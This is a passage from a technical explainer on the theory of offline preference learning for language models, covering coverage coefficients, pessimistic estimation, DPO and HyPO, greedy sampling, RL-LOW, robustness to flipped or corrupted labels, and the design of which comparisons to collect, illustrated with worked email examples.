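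Density ratios can overstate how poor the coverage is because they don't account for how responses are related. In the example with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), the response (0, 1) never appears in the data, so a policy that produces it has an infinite density ratio, even though the response's linear coefficient relative to (½, ½) is 1.

Density ratios can also overstate coverage. Suppose people compare funny emails only with equally funny ones, and plain emails only with plain ones. Every kind of email appears often, so the density ratios are small, but no pair shows whether people prefer funny emails to plain ones. Density ratios are reliable only if the dataset also pairs the responses suitably, for example by drawing the two responses in each pair independently.

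### A coefficient for preference data

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a coefficient that takes the pairing into account and also works for rewards that are not linear. For a candidate reward function r, let e = r* − r be its error, where r* is the true reward. The coefficient of a policy π relative to a reference policy π₀ is the largest value, over all the candidates, of

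(E_π[e] − E_π₀[e]) / √E_data[(e(A) − e(B))²],

or zero if that is negative. The numerator is the average error in the advantage of π over π₀. The denominator is the root-mean-square error in the reward difference between the two compared responses, A and B. A large coefficient means that some candidate reward fits the compared pairs well and is still badly wrong about the policy.

The formula uses a pair of policies because labels depend only on reward differences. If a candidate reward function is too low by 5 for every response, its reward differences are still correct, so the denominator is zero. With π alone in the numerator, the error would be 5 and the coefficient infinite. Subtracting the average error under π₀ removes the 5. This subtraction serves the same purpose as Zhu and colleagues' reference vector. For linear rewards, the new coefficient, computed on the recorded pairs, is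 at most √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w).

If π and π₀ are the same policy, the coefficient is zero, because comparing a policy with itself requires no data. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend taking π₀ from the policies that produced the dataset. The goal can then be to do at least as well as the responses in the dataset.

### Why judgements of whole responses need more coverage

Zhan and colleagues also study tasks with several steps, in which a person compares two complete sequences of actions, called trajectories. A language model's response is a trajectory with one token per step. Zhan and colleagues prove that when people compare only whole trajectories, it is not enough for the data to cover each step of the best policy separately. That is enough in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner observes a reward at every step.

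Suppose an email's opening and closing can each be warm or cool. People compare only two versions, one with a warm opening and cool closing and the other with the reverse, and their choices split evenly. Warmth might add 0.5 to the reward in both places or subtract 0.5 in both. The labels look the same either way, but the best email is warm throughout in the first case and cool throughout in the second. For any email, the losses relative to each case's best email add up to 1.

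At each step, half of the data is warm and half is cool, so the per-step density ratio of any policy is at most 2. Separate ratings for the opening and the closing would resolve the uncertainty, but a single score for the whole email would not. The difficulty therefore comes from judging whole responses rather than from using comparisons instead of scores.

Zhan and colleagues show that for any per-step limit C above 1 and any task of at least two steps, there is a dataset distribution for which the worst-case suboptimality is at least a constant times min(C − 1, 1). This bound does not depend on the number of comparisons N. If C instead limits the density ratio of whole trajectories, the lower bound becomes a constant times min(C − 1, √((C − 1)/N)), which shrinks as N grows, and their method nearly matches it.

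The amount of data needed to cover whole trajectories can grow exponentially with their length. A ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps can multiply to 2²⁰, or about a million. These are worst-case results, and far less data may be enough when the reward depends on a few shared features.

### How poor is coverage in language models?

Published density ratios are very large. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 training run by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio between the trained policy and the initial model exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. Ye and colleagues also compared two of Google's small Gemma models, using the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model as a source of training data for the 2-billion-parameter one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them averaged 456.4 over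 15,000 prompts, which corresponds to a typical density ratio of around 10¹⁹⁸. Ye and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to learn the best policy from a dataset collected in advance.

Song and colleagues report smaller divergences for shorter responses. They used DPO to train two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, to summarise posts in at most 53 tokens. The average divergence from the reference model was 44.9 for the smaller model and 68.95 for the larger. Adding an explicit penalty for diverging from the reference model reduced these figures to 27.07 and 48.98, which still correspond to ratios of more than 10¹¹ and 10²¹.

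Such numbers can arise without a drastic change in how the model writes. A divergence of 44.9 over 53 tokens averages about 0.85 per token, which corresponds to a typical probability ratio of 2.3. Today's models often write much longer responses than these summaries, and over 500 tokens the same ratio per token would compound to about 10¹⁸⁴. The Gemma figure may therefore be large in good part because the responses are long.

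These ratios do not measure how many extra comparisons are needed. Song and colleagues' figures, and the one from 2022, measure the distance from an initial or reference model, which need not have produced the preference data. All of the figures also count every wording as a separate response. But two emails with the same content in different words may have nearly the same features, in which case comparing one is almost as useful as comparing the other. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful text to occupy relatively few dimensions. If they are right, the linear coefficient could be moderate even where the density ratio is very large.

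Some datasets would be inadequate even in low dimension. In the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 data, every pair compares a response from a large model with one from a much smaller model. Those pairs probably vary most in whatever separates strong responses from weak ones. A policy that already writes strong responses may need information about other differences. The figures above also assume fixed data, whereas *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses how coverage changes as the policy being trained supplies new responses.

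### Can anyone check the coverage of a real dataset?

For a frozen feature map and an existing policy, the linear coefficient is easy to compute and requires no labels. The analyst generates responses from the policy, averages their features, subtracts the reference vector and combines the result with Σ.

The coefficient that matters most for suboptimality is the one for the best policy, and that policy depends on the unknown θ*. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, in offline learning generally, nobody can therefore compute this coefficient exactly from the data. It suggests approximate diagnostics such as estimated density ratios, effective sample sizes and ridge leverage scores. A ridge leverage score is zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z for a single feature difference z, divided by n in some conventions. A high score indicates responses unlike any that people compared.

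Density ratios can also be hard to compute because the analyst may not know how likely the source was to produce each response. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) face the same problem in their work on pre-training, *The Coverage Principle*. They replace the largest ratio with a coverage profile, the probability that a response from the target distribution is at least N times as likely there as under the model, so a single outlying response has little effect. In their graph-reasoning experiments, when N was large, the profile was better than the Kullback–Leibler divergence at predicting whether one of N attempts would succeed. But they warn that the profile also can't be estimated in general, since it depends on an unknown distribution.

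Computing the coefficient for the policy that looks best under θ̂, instead of for the best policy, can give false reassurance. In the three-email example, the labels don't determine the weight of humour, so a fitting method that favours small weights will set it to zero. The policy that writes the courteous email then looks best, and its coefficient is 1. But if the true parameters are (1, 2), the best policy writes the funny email, and its coefficient is infinite.

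## What can be guaranteed from the offline data alone?

The simplest way to use a recorded dataset is to compute θ̂ and always choose the response with the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method can fail no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains. In their example, with one prompt and four responses, its expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

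Their numbers could describe four emails, one with slang, one with a friendly greeting, one with both and one with neither. The true weight is −1 for slang and 0.1 for a greeting.

| Email | Features (slang, greeting) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and greeting | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| Slang only | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Plain | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Greeting only | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

People compare the two slang emails with each other n − 1 times, so the weight of a greeting eventually becomes clear. But only one person ever compares slang with no slang, by choosing between the slang-only email and the plain one. There is a 27% chance that this person picks the slang. If that happens, the maximum likelihood estimate almost always gives slang a positive weight, so the learner writes one of the slang emails and loses at least 1. For large n the expected suboptimality is therefore about 0.27, and a million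 more comparisons of the two slang emails would not reduce it. (The published proof assumes n above 500 and uses cruder estimates, which is why the theorem has 0.1. The one label that matters is just as likely to mislead in a smaller dataset.)

Choosing the response with the highest estimated reward makes estimation errors more harmful. Estimates for rarely compared responses are often far too high or far too low, and a learner that maximises tends to pick the ones that are too high. Suppose one response has a well-measured reward of 1, and 20 rarely compared responses have true rewards of 0. If the estimates for those 20 have independent normal errors with a standard error of 1.2, the chance that at least one of them looks better than the good response is about 99%. A language model can choose among far more than 20 responses. Gao and colleagues observed in 2022 that as training against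 a learned reward continues, the true reward first rises and then falls. Zhu and colleagues connect this effect with their own result.

### Judging policies by their lower limits

A pessimistic learner avoids this failure by judging each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. If one response has an estimated reward of 1.0 ± 0.1 and another has 1.5 ± 1.2, their lower limits are 0.9 and 0.3, so the learner picks the first response.

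Zhu and colleagues apply this idea to the maximum likelihood estimate in four steps:

1. Compute θ̂ from the recorded labels.
2. Form the set of all allowed parameters θ with ‖θ̂ − θ‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ f, where f is the computable error bound from their lemma.
3. For each policy, find the lowest average reward over that set, which is w · θ̂ − f · √(wᵀ(Σ+λI)⁻¹w).
4. Choose the policy for which this lower limit is highest.

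As before, w is the policy's average feature vector minus a reference vector. The square root is the policy's concentrability coefficient, so a poorly covered policy gets a large deduction.

In the slang example, we can use the plain email as the reference. A set that contains the true parameters 95% of the time can't rule out a dislike of slang from a single label, because such a label is misleading 27% of the time. Both slang emails therefore have lower limits below zero. The learner writes the greeting-only email if the data show clearly enough that people like greetings, and otherwise writes the plain email, so it loses at most 0.1.

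The reference must be well chosen, though. Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data, which here is the slang-only email's, since that email appears in every comparison. Relative to that email, the plain and greeting-only emails are the poorly covered ones. The pessimistic learner would then always write slang and lose at least 1, which is worse than acting on the plain estimate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the best email's coefficient relative to that reference is about √n, which makes the guarantee too weak to rule out such a loss.

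The proof of the upper bound is short. Let J(π) be the true average reward of a policy relative to the reference, and Ĵ(π) its lower limit. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest lower limit. The last bracket is never positive as long as the set contains θ*, because a lower limit then can't exceed the true value. That leaves the uncertainty about the best policy, so the suboptimality is at most

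2f · √(w*ᵀ(Σ+λI)⁻¹w*),

where w* belongs to the best policy. The uncertainty about every other policy has dropped out, which is why single-policy coverage is enough. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*, so if the best policy is poorly covered, the learner still competes with the best of the well-covered ones.

Pessimism can still be costly. If the response with the estimate of 1.5 ± 1.2 is really worth 2.7 and the other is worth 0.9, the pessimistic choice loses 1.8. Zhu and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Let Λ be a limit on the best policy's coefficient. With enough data, more than six features and Λ of at least 2, they construct a family of problems on which every algorithm has a worst-case suboptimality of at least a constant times

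Λ · √(d/n).

In their construction, each prompt has two promising responses, but one of them appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of that prompt's comparisons. If Λ is 10 and a prompt has 10,000 comparisons, only 200 involve the rarer response. When the compared responses are about equally likely to be preferred, the standard error of the rarer response's estimated reward is about 0.14. If the two promising responses differ in reward by 0.1, any algorithm will often choose the wrong one.

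The upper and lower bounds match in Λ, d and n, but the upper bound also contains the reward-range factor 1/γ. For a range of 5, two features, 95% confidence and the unspecified constant set to 1, f stays above 1 until the dataset has about 113,000 comparisons. With fewer, a learner following the formula would not choose an email one unit more courteous than a plain one, even if courtesy had an estimated weight of 1 and nearly every comparison concerned it. The sharper local bound of Jun and colleagues would give a smaller deduction, but its burn-in condition applies to every compared pair. A pair that only one person compared, such as slang against no slang, can never meet that condition, so the analyst would have to discard such comparisons first.

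### Rewards that are not linear

The formula in step 3 only works for linear rewards. Zhan and colleagues have an algorithm, FREEHAND, that in principle works for any class of reward functions. It keeps every function in the class whose log-likelihood is within some slack ζ of the maximum. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of responses:

π̂ = argmax over π of the minimum over r in the set of (E_π[r] − E_ref[r]).

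In the example where 73 of 100 people preferred email A, a slack of 1.92 keeps all reward differences from 0.57 to 1.45, which is almost the same as the usual 95% range. If all 100 had preferred A, the set would run from about 3.9 to the upper limit the analyst had assumed. The method would still give a usable lower limit, even though maximum likelihood would have no finite estimate.

For any target policy with coefficient C, the learned policy falls short of the target by at most a constant times

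(C/γ) · √(log(K/δ) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here K measures the size of the class by the number of functions needed to approximate all the others. For linear rewards log K is roughly d, and the result matches that of Zhu and colleagues apart from logarithmic factors. Since C is zero for the reference itself, a policy learned with the recorded responses as the reference is at least as good as they are on average, with the same probability. This assumes that the preference model is right and that the class contains the true reward.

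Each candidate policy has its own worst-case reward function, and searching over both policies and reward functions is computationally intractable in general. To address this, Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the hard limit on the likelihood with a penalty for reward functions that fit the labels badly.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do something similar with neural networks. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and trains it further to minimise

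(average reward of selected responses − average reward of reference responses) + b · (loss on the recorded labels).

The experimenters sample 64 responses from a base model and select the one the reward model scores highest. Training lowers the scores of responses the reward model currently overrates, while the second term keeps the reward model consistent with the labels. The weight b, which the experimenters set by hand, controls how pessimistic the result is.

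The PET experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, Pythia models with 1 billion parameters, and a larger language model as the judge. Policies were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, both with and without a Kullback–Leibler penalty for deviating from the reference model.

| Reward model | Penalty during PPO | Win rate against human summaries | Divergence from the reference model |
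|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to very poor summaries and the pessimistic one did not, which is good evidence that PET removes many of the overestimates that a policy would otherwise exploit. But PET's 40.8% is hardly better than the ordinary model's 40.2% with the usual penalty. The benefit was clearer when the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone and the experimenters knew the true reward. PET scored 98.3 on that task, against 91.8 for ordinary PPO with the penalty and 95.0 for DPO. Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee that resembles FREEHAND's, but it covers policies that sample several responses and keep the best, not the PPO policies in the table.

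### Why does DPO need more coverage?

The Kullback–Leibler penalty is a rough form of pessimism. It discourages responses that the reference model rarely writes, whether or not the preference data contains similar ones. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a theoretical reason for using the penalty. DPO's derivation starts from the same penalty, but its training loss involves only the recorded responses, and Song and colleagues prove that this makes a large difference.

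Suppose there are three possible responses and the reference model writes only two of them. If we multiply the best policy's probabilities for those two by 0.9 and give the remaining 10% to the third, the ratio between the probabilities of the two recorded responses stays the same, so the DPO loss doesn't change. With β = 0.1, the implied reward of each recorded response, β log(π/π_ref), falls by only about 0.01. Song and colleagues' proof allows for this by assuming that DPO learns the implied rewards of the recorded responses almost exactly. Even then, DPO may put some probability on the third response, which could be terrible. Since the reference model never writes that response, the policy's divergence from the reference model is infinite, and so is its loss under the penalised objective.

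Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty would be finite. If the reference model wrote the third response with probability 10⁻²⁰, the penalty for writing it 10% of the time would be about 0.44. The policy would still write an unexamined response 10% of the time, and the DPO loss would not discourage it.

DPO has a guarantee if the reference model covers every policy. The learned policy's suboptimality is then at most a constant times the product of the global coverage coefficient and the root-mean-square error of the implied rewards. For ordinary text, the global coverage coefficient is extremely large.

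Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model needs less coverage than DPO, because developers compute the penalty on responses that the current policy has just written. A policy that started to write the third response would incur the penalty immediately. Song and colleagues show that if all learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the final policy's divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′/β. The data then have to cover only policies within that bound. Developers can limit a reward model's scores by clipping them, but DPO has no separate scores to clip.

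A weaker coverage requirement can still be demanding. For R′ = 5 and β = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 100, which allows enormous density ratios. Coverage of the best policy alone is enough for explicit pessimism, but Song and colleagues conjecture that it is not enough for the ordinary penalty.

Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation or HyPO, adds the missing penalty to DPO. At each training step, the developers compute the DPO loss on some recorded comparisons, generate fresh responses from the current policy, and use these to estimate its divergence from the reference model. They need no new labels and no reward model. (The word "hybrid" therefore means something different here from learning with both old and new human comparisons.)

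HyPO did better than DPO on summarization, with GPT-4 as the judge. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO's win rate was 46.4% and DPO's was 42.2%. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the rates were 50.5% and 44.4%. HyPO also drifted less from the reference model than DPO did when training ran for five passes through the data instead of one.

The results for general chat, using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, were more mixed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests instruction following, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which tests conversation, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's summaries win less often than PPO's, and that their theory may not explain every advantage of reinforcement learning. They suggest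 that a separate reward model may generalise better.

### When is the plain estimate enough?

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, October 2025) seems to contradict the case for pessimism. It proves that a learner can use the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward without a pessimistic correction if its objective includes the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The method fits a reward r̂ to the labels and uses the policy that would be best under the penalty if r̂ were correct. The paper writes η for 1/β, so a larger η means a weaker penalty.

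For true and estimated rewards between 0 and 1, they show that this policy is within ε of the best penalised objective, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of comparisons is at least

6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(K/δ) / ε.

K is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures how well the data cover the reference policy. This bound scales with 1/ε, whereas the guarantees for pessimism above require a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε².

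The faster rate comes from the penalty, which makes the policy respond gradually to the estimated reward. A tiny error in that estimate only shifts some probability between responses, whereas without the penalty it can switch the policy from always writing one response to always writing another. For two responses, an error of e in the reward difference lowers the penalized objective by approximately η · p(1 − p) · e²/2, where p is the best policy's probability of writing one of them. With η = 1, an error of 0.2 lowers the objective by at most about 0.005, and halving the error reduces the loss to about a quarter.

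The penalty also limits how far an optimal policy can move from the reference policy. If a policy is optimal for some reward between 0 and 1, it gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the reference policy. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover all these optimal policies, up to a factor of e^η.

This is consistent with the failure of the plain estimate because the assumptions differ. Zhu and colleagues' example has no penalty, so the best policy always writes the same email. The example also breaks the coverage condition: nobody ever sees the greeting-only email, so C is infinite for any reference policy that could write it.

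Coverage matters here as much as the penalty does. Suppose η = 1 in the slang dataset and the reference policy writes each of the four emails a quarter of the time. Under the penalised objective, acting on the plain estimate still loses about 0.18 on average, however large n is, because the weight of slang depends on a single label. When people compare single steps instead of whole responses, Zhan and colleagues also use the plain estimate, but they accept a similar coverage condition, that one of the two options in each comparison must range over all the available actions.

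The guarantee also weakens quickly as the penalty gets smaller. The factor 6η · e^(2η+1) is about 120 for η = 1 but about 79 billion for η = 10 (β = 0.1). As η goes to infinity, the penalty goes to zero and no guarantee remains.

Another problem is that Wu and colleagues define C using the responses in the dataset, which would make it infinite for any language model that can write a response outside the dataset. It seems more useful to define C using the distribution the responses were drawn from. C is then 1 if developers drew both responses in each pair independently from the reference model. In that case, with a strong penalty, pessimism may well be unnecessary. The result is much less reassuring for someone who has inherited comparisons of other models' responses.

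Wu and colleagues tested only the online version of their method, in simulations with six fixed responses and η = 1. Acting on the plain estimate did about as well as optimism (trying whatever has the highest reward consistent with the data), with slightly higher total loss.

### How fast does the loss fall in one particular problem?

The 1/√n rate in the guarantees for pessimism describes the worst problem for each n, and that problem changes as n grows, so the loss on a fixed problem can fall much faster. Suppose that people compare the same two responses n times, and that the true rewards differ by 0.1. With 1,000 labels, the majority favours the worse response about 5.7% of the time, so choosing the majority's favourite gives an expected loss of about 0.006. With 10,000 labels, the probability of a wrong majority is about 3 in 10 million. The expected loss therefore falls by a factor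 of about 200,000, whereas at a 1/√n rate it would fall by a factor of about 3. With 10,000 labels, the expected loss is largest when the rewards differ by around 0.015, where it is still about 0.003.

Chen and Tan prove that this exponential improvement also occurs in offline RLHF with many prompts and shared features. Their algorithm is RL-LOW, short for reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights. For each compared pair, it takes the share of people who preferred one response, clips the share to the range that the assumed reward limit allows, and converts it into an estimated reward difference. To compare two responses that people may never have compared directly, it writes their feature difference z as a weighted sum of recorded ones, z = Σⱼ uⱼzⱼ. It uses the weights that minimise

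Σⱼ uⱼ²/Nⱼ,

where Nⱼ is the proportion of the dataset devoted to pair j. This sum approximates the variance of the result, apart from a factor of 1/n and the effect of lopsided preferences.

For example, if the comparisons are split equally among the pairs A and B, B and C, and A and C, the best estimate for A against C gives the direct comparison a weight of two thirds. The route through B gets one third because it adds the errors of two estimates. Finally, for each prompt, RL-LOW picks a response that no other response beats.

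The smallest possible value of the sum is zᵀΣ⁻¹z, the square of the linear coverage coefficient for z. Chen and Tan combine it with the true reward gaps into one number for the difficulty of a problem:

H = the maximum of zᵀΣ⁻¹z / Δ²,

taken over all prompts and all responses other than the best. Here z is the feature difference between that response and the best one, and Δ is the difference in true reward. In the dataset with 99% of comparisons on courtesy and 1% on humour, a response that is worse by 1 because of one unit of humour contributes 100 to the maximum. A response that is worse by only 0.1 because of one unit of courtesy contributes about 101. A gap ten times smaller is thus about as much of an obstacle as having one hundredth as many comparisons.

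For large enough n, RL-LOW's expected suboptimality is at most e^(−n/(cH)), where c is a constant. Chen and Tan also prove a matching lower bound for problems in which one response is clearly the hardest to rule out. For each such problem there is another, with the same comparisons and an H between one and eight times as large, such that any algorithm's expected suboptimalities on the two add up to at least e^(−n/(c′H)). Therefore, no algorithm can in general improve the exponent by more than a constant factor. The constants c and c′ depend on the assumed reward limit, so a large reward range still weakens the guarantee.

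An analyst can't calculate H exactly, because it depends on the true rewards and the best responses. But RL-LOW can run without H, because its weights depend only on the features and on how often people compared each pair, and its loss still falls at a rate governed by H. Pessimistic maximum likelihood is harder to adapt, because its user has to choose a failure probability δ. To guarantee an expected loss of about e^(−n/H), the user would have to make δ about that small, which requires knowing H.

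RL-LOW needs broader coverage than pessimism because the data must cover bad responses as well as good ones. The exponential rate also assumes that each pair keeps a fixed share of the data as n grows. In the slang example, the crucial comparison makes up only 1/n of the data, so H grows in proportion to n. The bound e^(−n/(cH)) then stays roughly constant, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' result. For problems whose gaps may be arbitrarily small, Chen and Tan also prove a bound of order 1/√n, slightly better than the √(log n / n) they derive for the expected loss of pessimistic maximum likelihood.

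### What do wrong labels add?

All of these guarantees assume that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. But some labels may be recording errors or sabotage, or software may have flipped them at random to protect privacy. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) shows that random flips and deliberate corruption have different effects.

If each label flips with a known probability q, the statistical part of the bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q), which is 1.25 for q = 10%, 2 for 25% and 5 for 40%. Since the error falls as 1/√n, compensating for a flip rate of 25% takes four times as many labels. Maximum likelihood still works if the analyst replaces each predicted preference p with (1 − 2q)p + q, the probability of observing that label after the flips. Some earlier researchers thought a different loss function was necessary.

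Omitting the correction can change which option ranks highest, as well as the scale of the reward. Suppose that email A's reward is 3.4 higher than a plain email's, and people compare the two directly. Email B's reward is 3.2 higher than the plain email's, but the data connect them only through two steps of 1.6 each. If 10% of the labels are flipped and the analyst doesn't know it, the estimated differences tend towards 1.9 for A and 2.4 for B, because flips shrink large differences more than small ones. The analyst would then prefer the wrong email, and more labels of the same kind would make this mistake more likely.

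Deliberate corruption leaves uncertainty about the reward difference that no amount of data removes, even for an analyst who knows how common the corruption is. Suppose that 73% of the labels favour A and that an adversary controls 5% of all labels. The share of honest labels favouring A could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.8%, so the reward difference could be anywhere from 0.92 to 1.20. The uncertainty is worse for a lopsided pair. If 97% of the labels favour A and the adversary still controls 5%, the difference could be 3.4 or anything larger.

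Weng and colleagues show that an adversary who controls a fraction α of the labels adds a term to the loss bound proportional to the best policy's coverage coefficient times α, where earlier bounds had the square root of α. With a coefficient of 10, corruption of 1% and constants of 1, the added term falls from 1 to 0.1. They also show that this linear dependence on α is the best possible for the underlying estimation problem. If random flips happen before the corruption, the added term grows by the same factor of 1/(1 − 2q), because the flips make the honest labels less informative but don't affect the corrupted ones.

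These results assume that every label has the same chance of corruption. An adversary who could choose which labels to change would be more dangerous when coverage is poor. In the dataset of 10,000 comparisons, an adversary who could change 1% of the labels could change all 100 that concern humour.

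## Why can a bound that depends on the true reward not choose the next comparisons?

RL-LOW's loss falls at a rate that depends on the true reward gaps, but running RL-LOW does not require knowing them. Similarly, some sorting programs finish sooner when a list is nearly in order, and a theorem can state their running time in terms of how disordered the list is, although the programs never use that figure. A learner that chose its comparisons by minimising a bound like RL-LOW's would need to know the gaps, because it would have to calculate the bound for every option before it collected the first label.

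Suppose the learner can buy n comparisons and has to divide them among the available pairs. Write s_z for the share that goes to pairs with feature difference z. The information matrix for these shares is

H(s, θ*) = Σ_z s_z σ′(θ* · z) zzᵀ,

and the standard error of the estimated reward difference for a target z₀ is √(z₀ᵀH(s, θ*)⁻¹z₀ / n). The sharp local bound is a multiple of this standard error, and the learner wants the shares that make it smallest. If a recorded dataset already exists, its comparisons add an information matrix of their own, which contains θ* in the same way.

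For any given θ, the best shares are easy to compute because the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also global. But the best shares depend on θ, and the learner doesn't know its true value, θ*. It can learn θ* only from labels, and it is still deciding which labels to collect. Someone who already knew θ* could compute the best shares but would have no reason to collect labels.

This circularity arises because raters give choices instead of measurements. If they could report the reward difference between two responses as a number, with the same random error for every pair, the information matrix would be a constant times the data matrix. The data matrix does not depend on the rewards, so the learner could work out the best shares in advance.

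### An example with three responses

Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards 0, 1 and 4. Each has its own reward parameter, and they share no features. The aim is to estimate the reward difference between A and C as precisely as possible from n comparisons.

If two responses differ in reward by t, the estimated difference has a variance of about V(t)/m after m labels, where

V(t) = 1/σ′(t) = 2 + e^t + e^(−t).

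This is the square of the usual standard error, which Shen and colleagues also use. Here V(1) is 5.09, V(3) is 22.1 and V(4) is 56.6.

Comparing A with C every time gives a variance of 56.6/n, because people choose C in about 98% of these comparisons and most labels therefore add very little information.

The alternative is to go through B. The learner spends a share s of the labels on A–B and the rest on B–C, then adds the two estimated differences. The variances add up too:

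5.09/(sn) + 22.1/((1 − s)n).

This is smallest when the two shares are in proportion to the square roots of 5.09 and 22.1, which are 2.26 and 4.70. So 32% of the labels should go to A–B and 68% to B–C, and the variance is then (2.26 + 4.70)²/n, or 48.4/n. To reach a standard error of 0.2, the learner needs about 1,210 labels if it goes through B, or about 1,420 if it compares A and C directly. Mixing the two routes doesn't help, because the information from each adds up, and a mixture's information per label is a weighted average of the better route's and the worse one's.

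If B's reward is 3 instead of 1, A–B becomes the lopsided pair and the best shares swap, with 68% on A–B and 32% on B–C. If the learner uses those shares when B's reward is 1, the variance is 75.8/n. That is 57% higher than with the right shares, so the learner needs 57% more labels for the same accuracy. It would have done better to compare A with C directly.

If all three rewards are equal, every label carries the same information. Direct comparison then has a variance of 4/n, while even the best detour has a variance of 16/n. The table shows the variance, multiplied by n, for each combination of true rewards and shares.

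| True rewards of A, B, C | All on A–C | 32% on A–B, 68% on B–C | 68% on A–B, 32% on B–C | Half on A–B, half on B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4 | 56.6 | 48.4 | 75.8 | 54.4 |
| 0, 3, 4 | 56.6 | 75.8 | 48.4 | 54.4 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 16 |

A learner with no labels can't tell which row applies. A large recorded dataset may not help either. A million old comparisons of A with C would establish that their rewards differ by 4 but give no information about B. The route through B is better only if B's reward lies between about 0.7 and 3.3, and the learner can't find that out without comparisons that include B.

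### The ideal allocation when the reward is known

In the example, the aim was to estimate one reward difference. Zhao and Jun study a learner that must predict which response people prefer in each pair on a fixed list. They first work out how someone who knew θ* would divide the labels.

For each pair, the estimated reward difference z · θ̂ has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true gap |z · θ*|. By the local bound, the error is at most a constant times

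√(log(n/δ)) · √(zᵀH(s, θ*)⁻¹z / n).

So there are enough labels once this is smaller than the true gap for every pair on the list. The pair with the largest ratio of standard error to gap is the last to meet the condition, and the ideal allocation makes that largest ratio as small as possible:

s* = argmin over s of the maximum over z of √(zᵀH(s, θ*)⁻¹z) / |z · θ*|.

The true parameters appear in the information matrix, where they determine how much information each label provides, and in the denominator, where they determine how much accuracy each pair requires.

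The denominator can matter far more than the information matrix. Suppose the list has two pairs, one differing by a unit of courtesy and the other by a unit of humour, and the true weights are 1 for courtesy and 0.1 for humour. A label carries slightly more information about humour, because that pair is closer to a tie. But the weight of humour has to be estimated ten times as precisely before its sign is clear, so the ideal allocation assigns about 99% of the labels to humour. If the weights were swapped, it would assign about 99% to courtesy. A learner that guessed the weights the wrong way round would need about 79 times as many labels as one using the ideal allocation, while a learner that split the labels equally would need about twice as many.

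An even split also becomes inefficient with more features. Zhao and Jun analyse a problem with d features, where each pair on the list differs in just one of them. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The common rule of comparing whichever pair has the widest confidence interval spreads the labels almost evenly. The number of labels it needs grows as d/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, whereas d + 1/ε² is enough for a learner that stops comparing a pair once its sign is clear. For ten features and ε = 0.1, the widest-interval rule needs about 11 times as many labels as the ideal allocation. The rule can be applied without knowing the gaps, but for the same reason it keeps comparing pairs whose sign is already clear.

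When the goal is a good policy, a bound can also depend on the true reward through the best policy. Zhu and colleagues' bound for pessimistic learning, for example, contains that policy's feature vector. In the earlier example with a plain, a courteous and a funny email, a learner that minimised this bound would collect only comparisons about courtesy if θ* = (1, 0), and only comparisons about humour if θ* = (1, 2). The learner doesn't know which email is best, so it can't use the bound to choose comparisons.

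For policies trained with a penalty for leaving the reference model, *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) uses a criterion that weights each error in the reward parameters by its effect on the policy. The weights come from the covariance of the response features under the policy that a given set of reward parameters would produce. With only two responses, which the reference model produces equally often, and a penalty strength β of 1, an error in their reward difference counts about 14 times as much when their rewards are equal as when they differ by 4. At a difference of 4, the policy produces the better response 98% of the time, and a small error hardly changes that. This criterion seems a more sensible target than accuracy on every pair, but the learner needs the unknown reward to compute the weights as well as the information matrix.

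### Locally optimal designs

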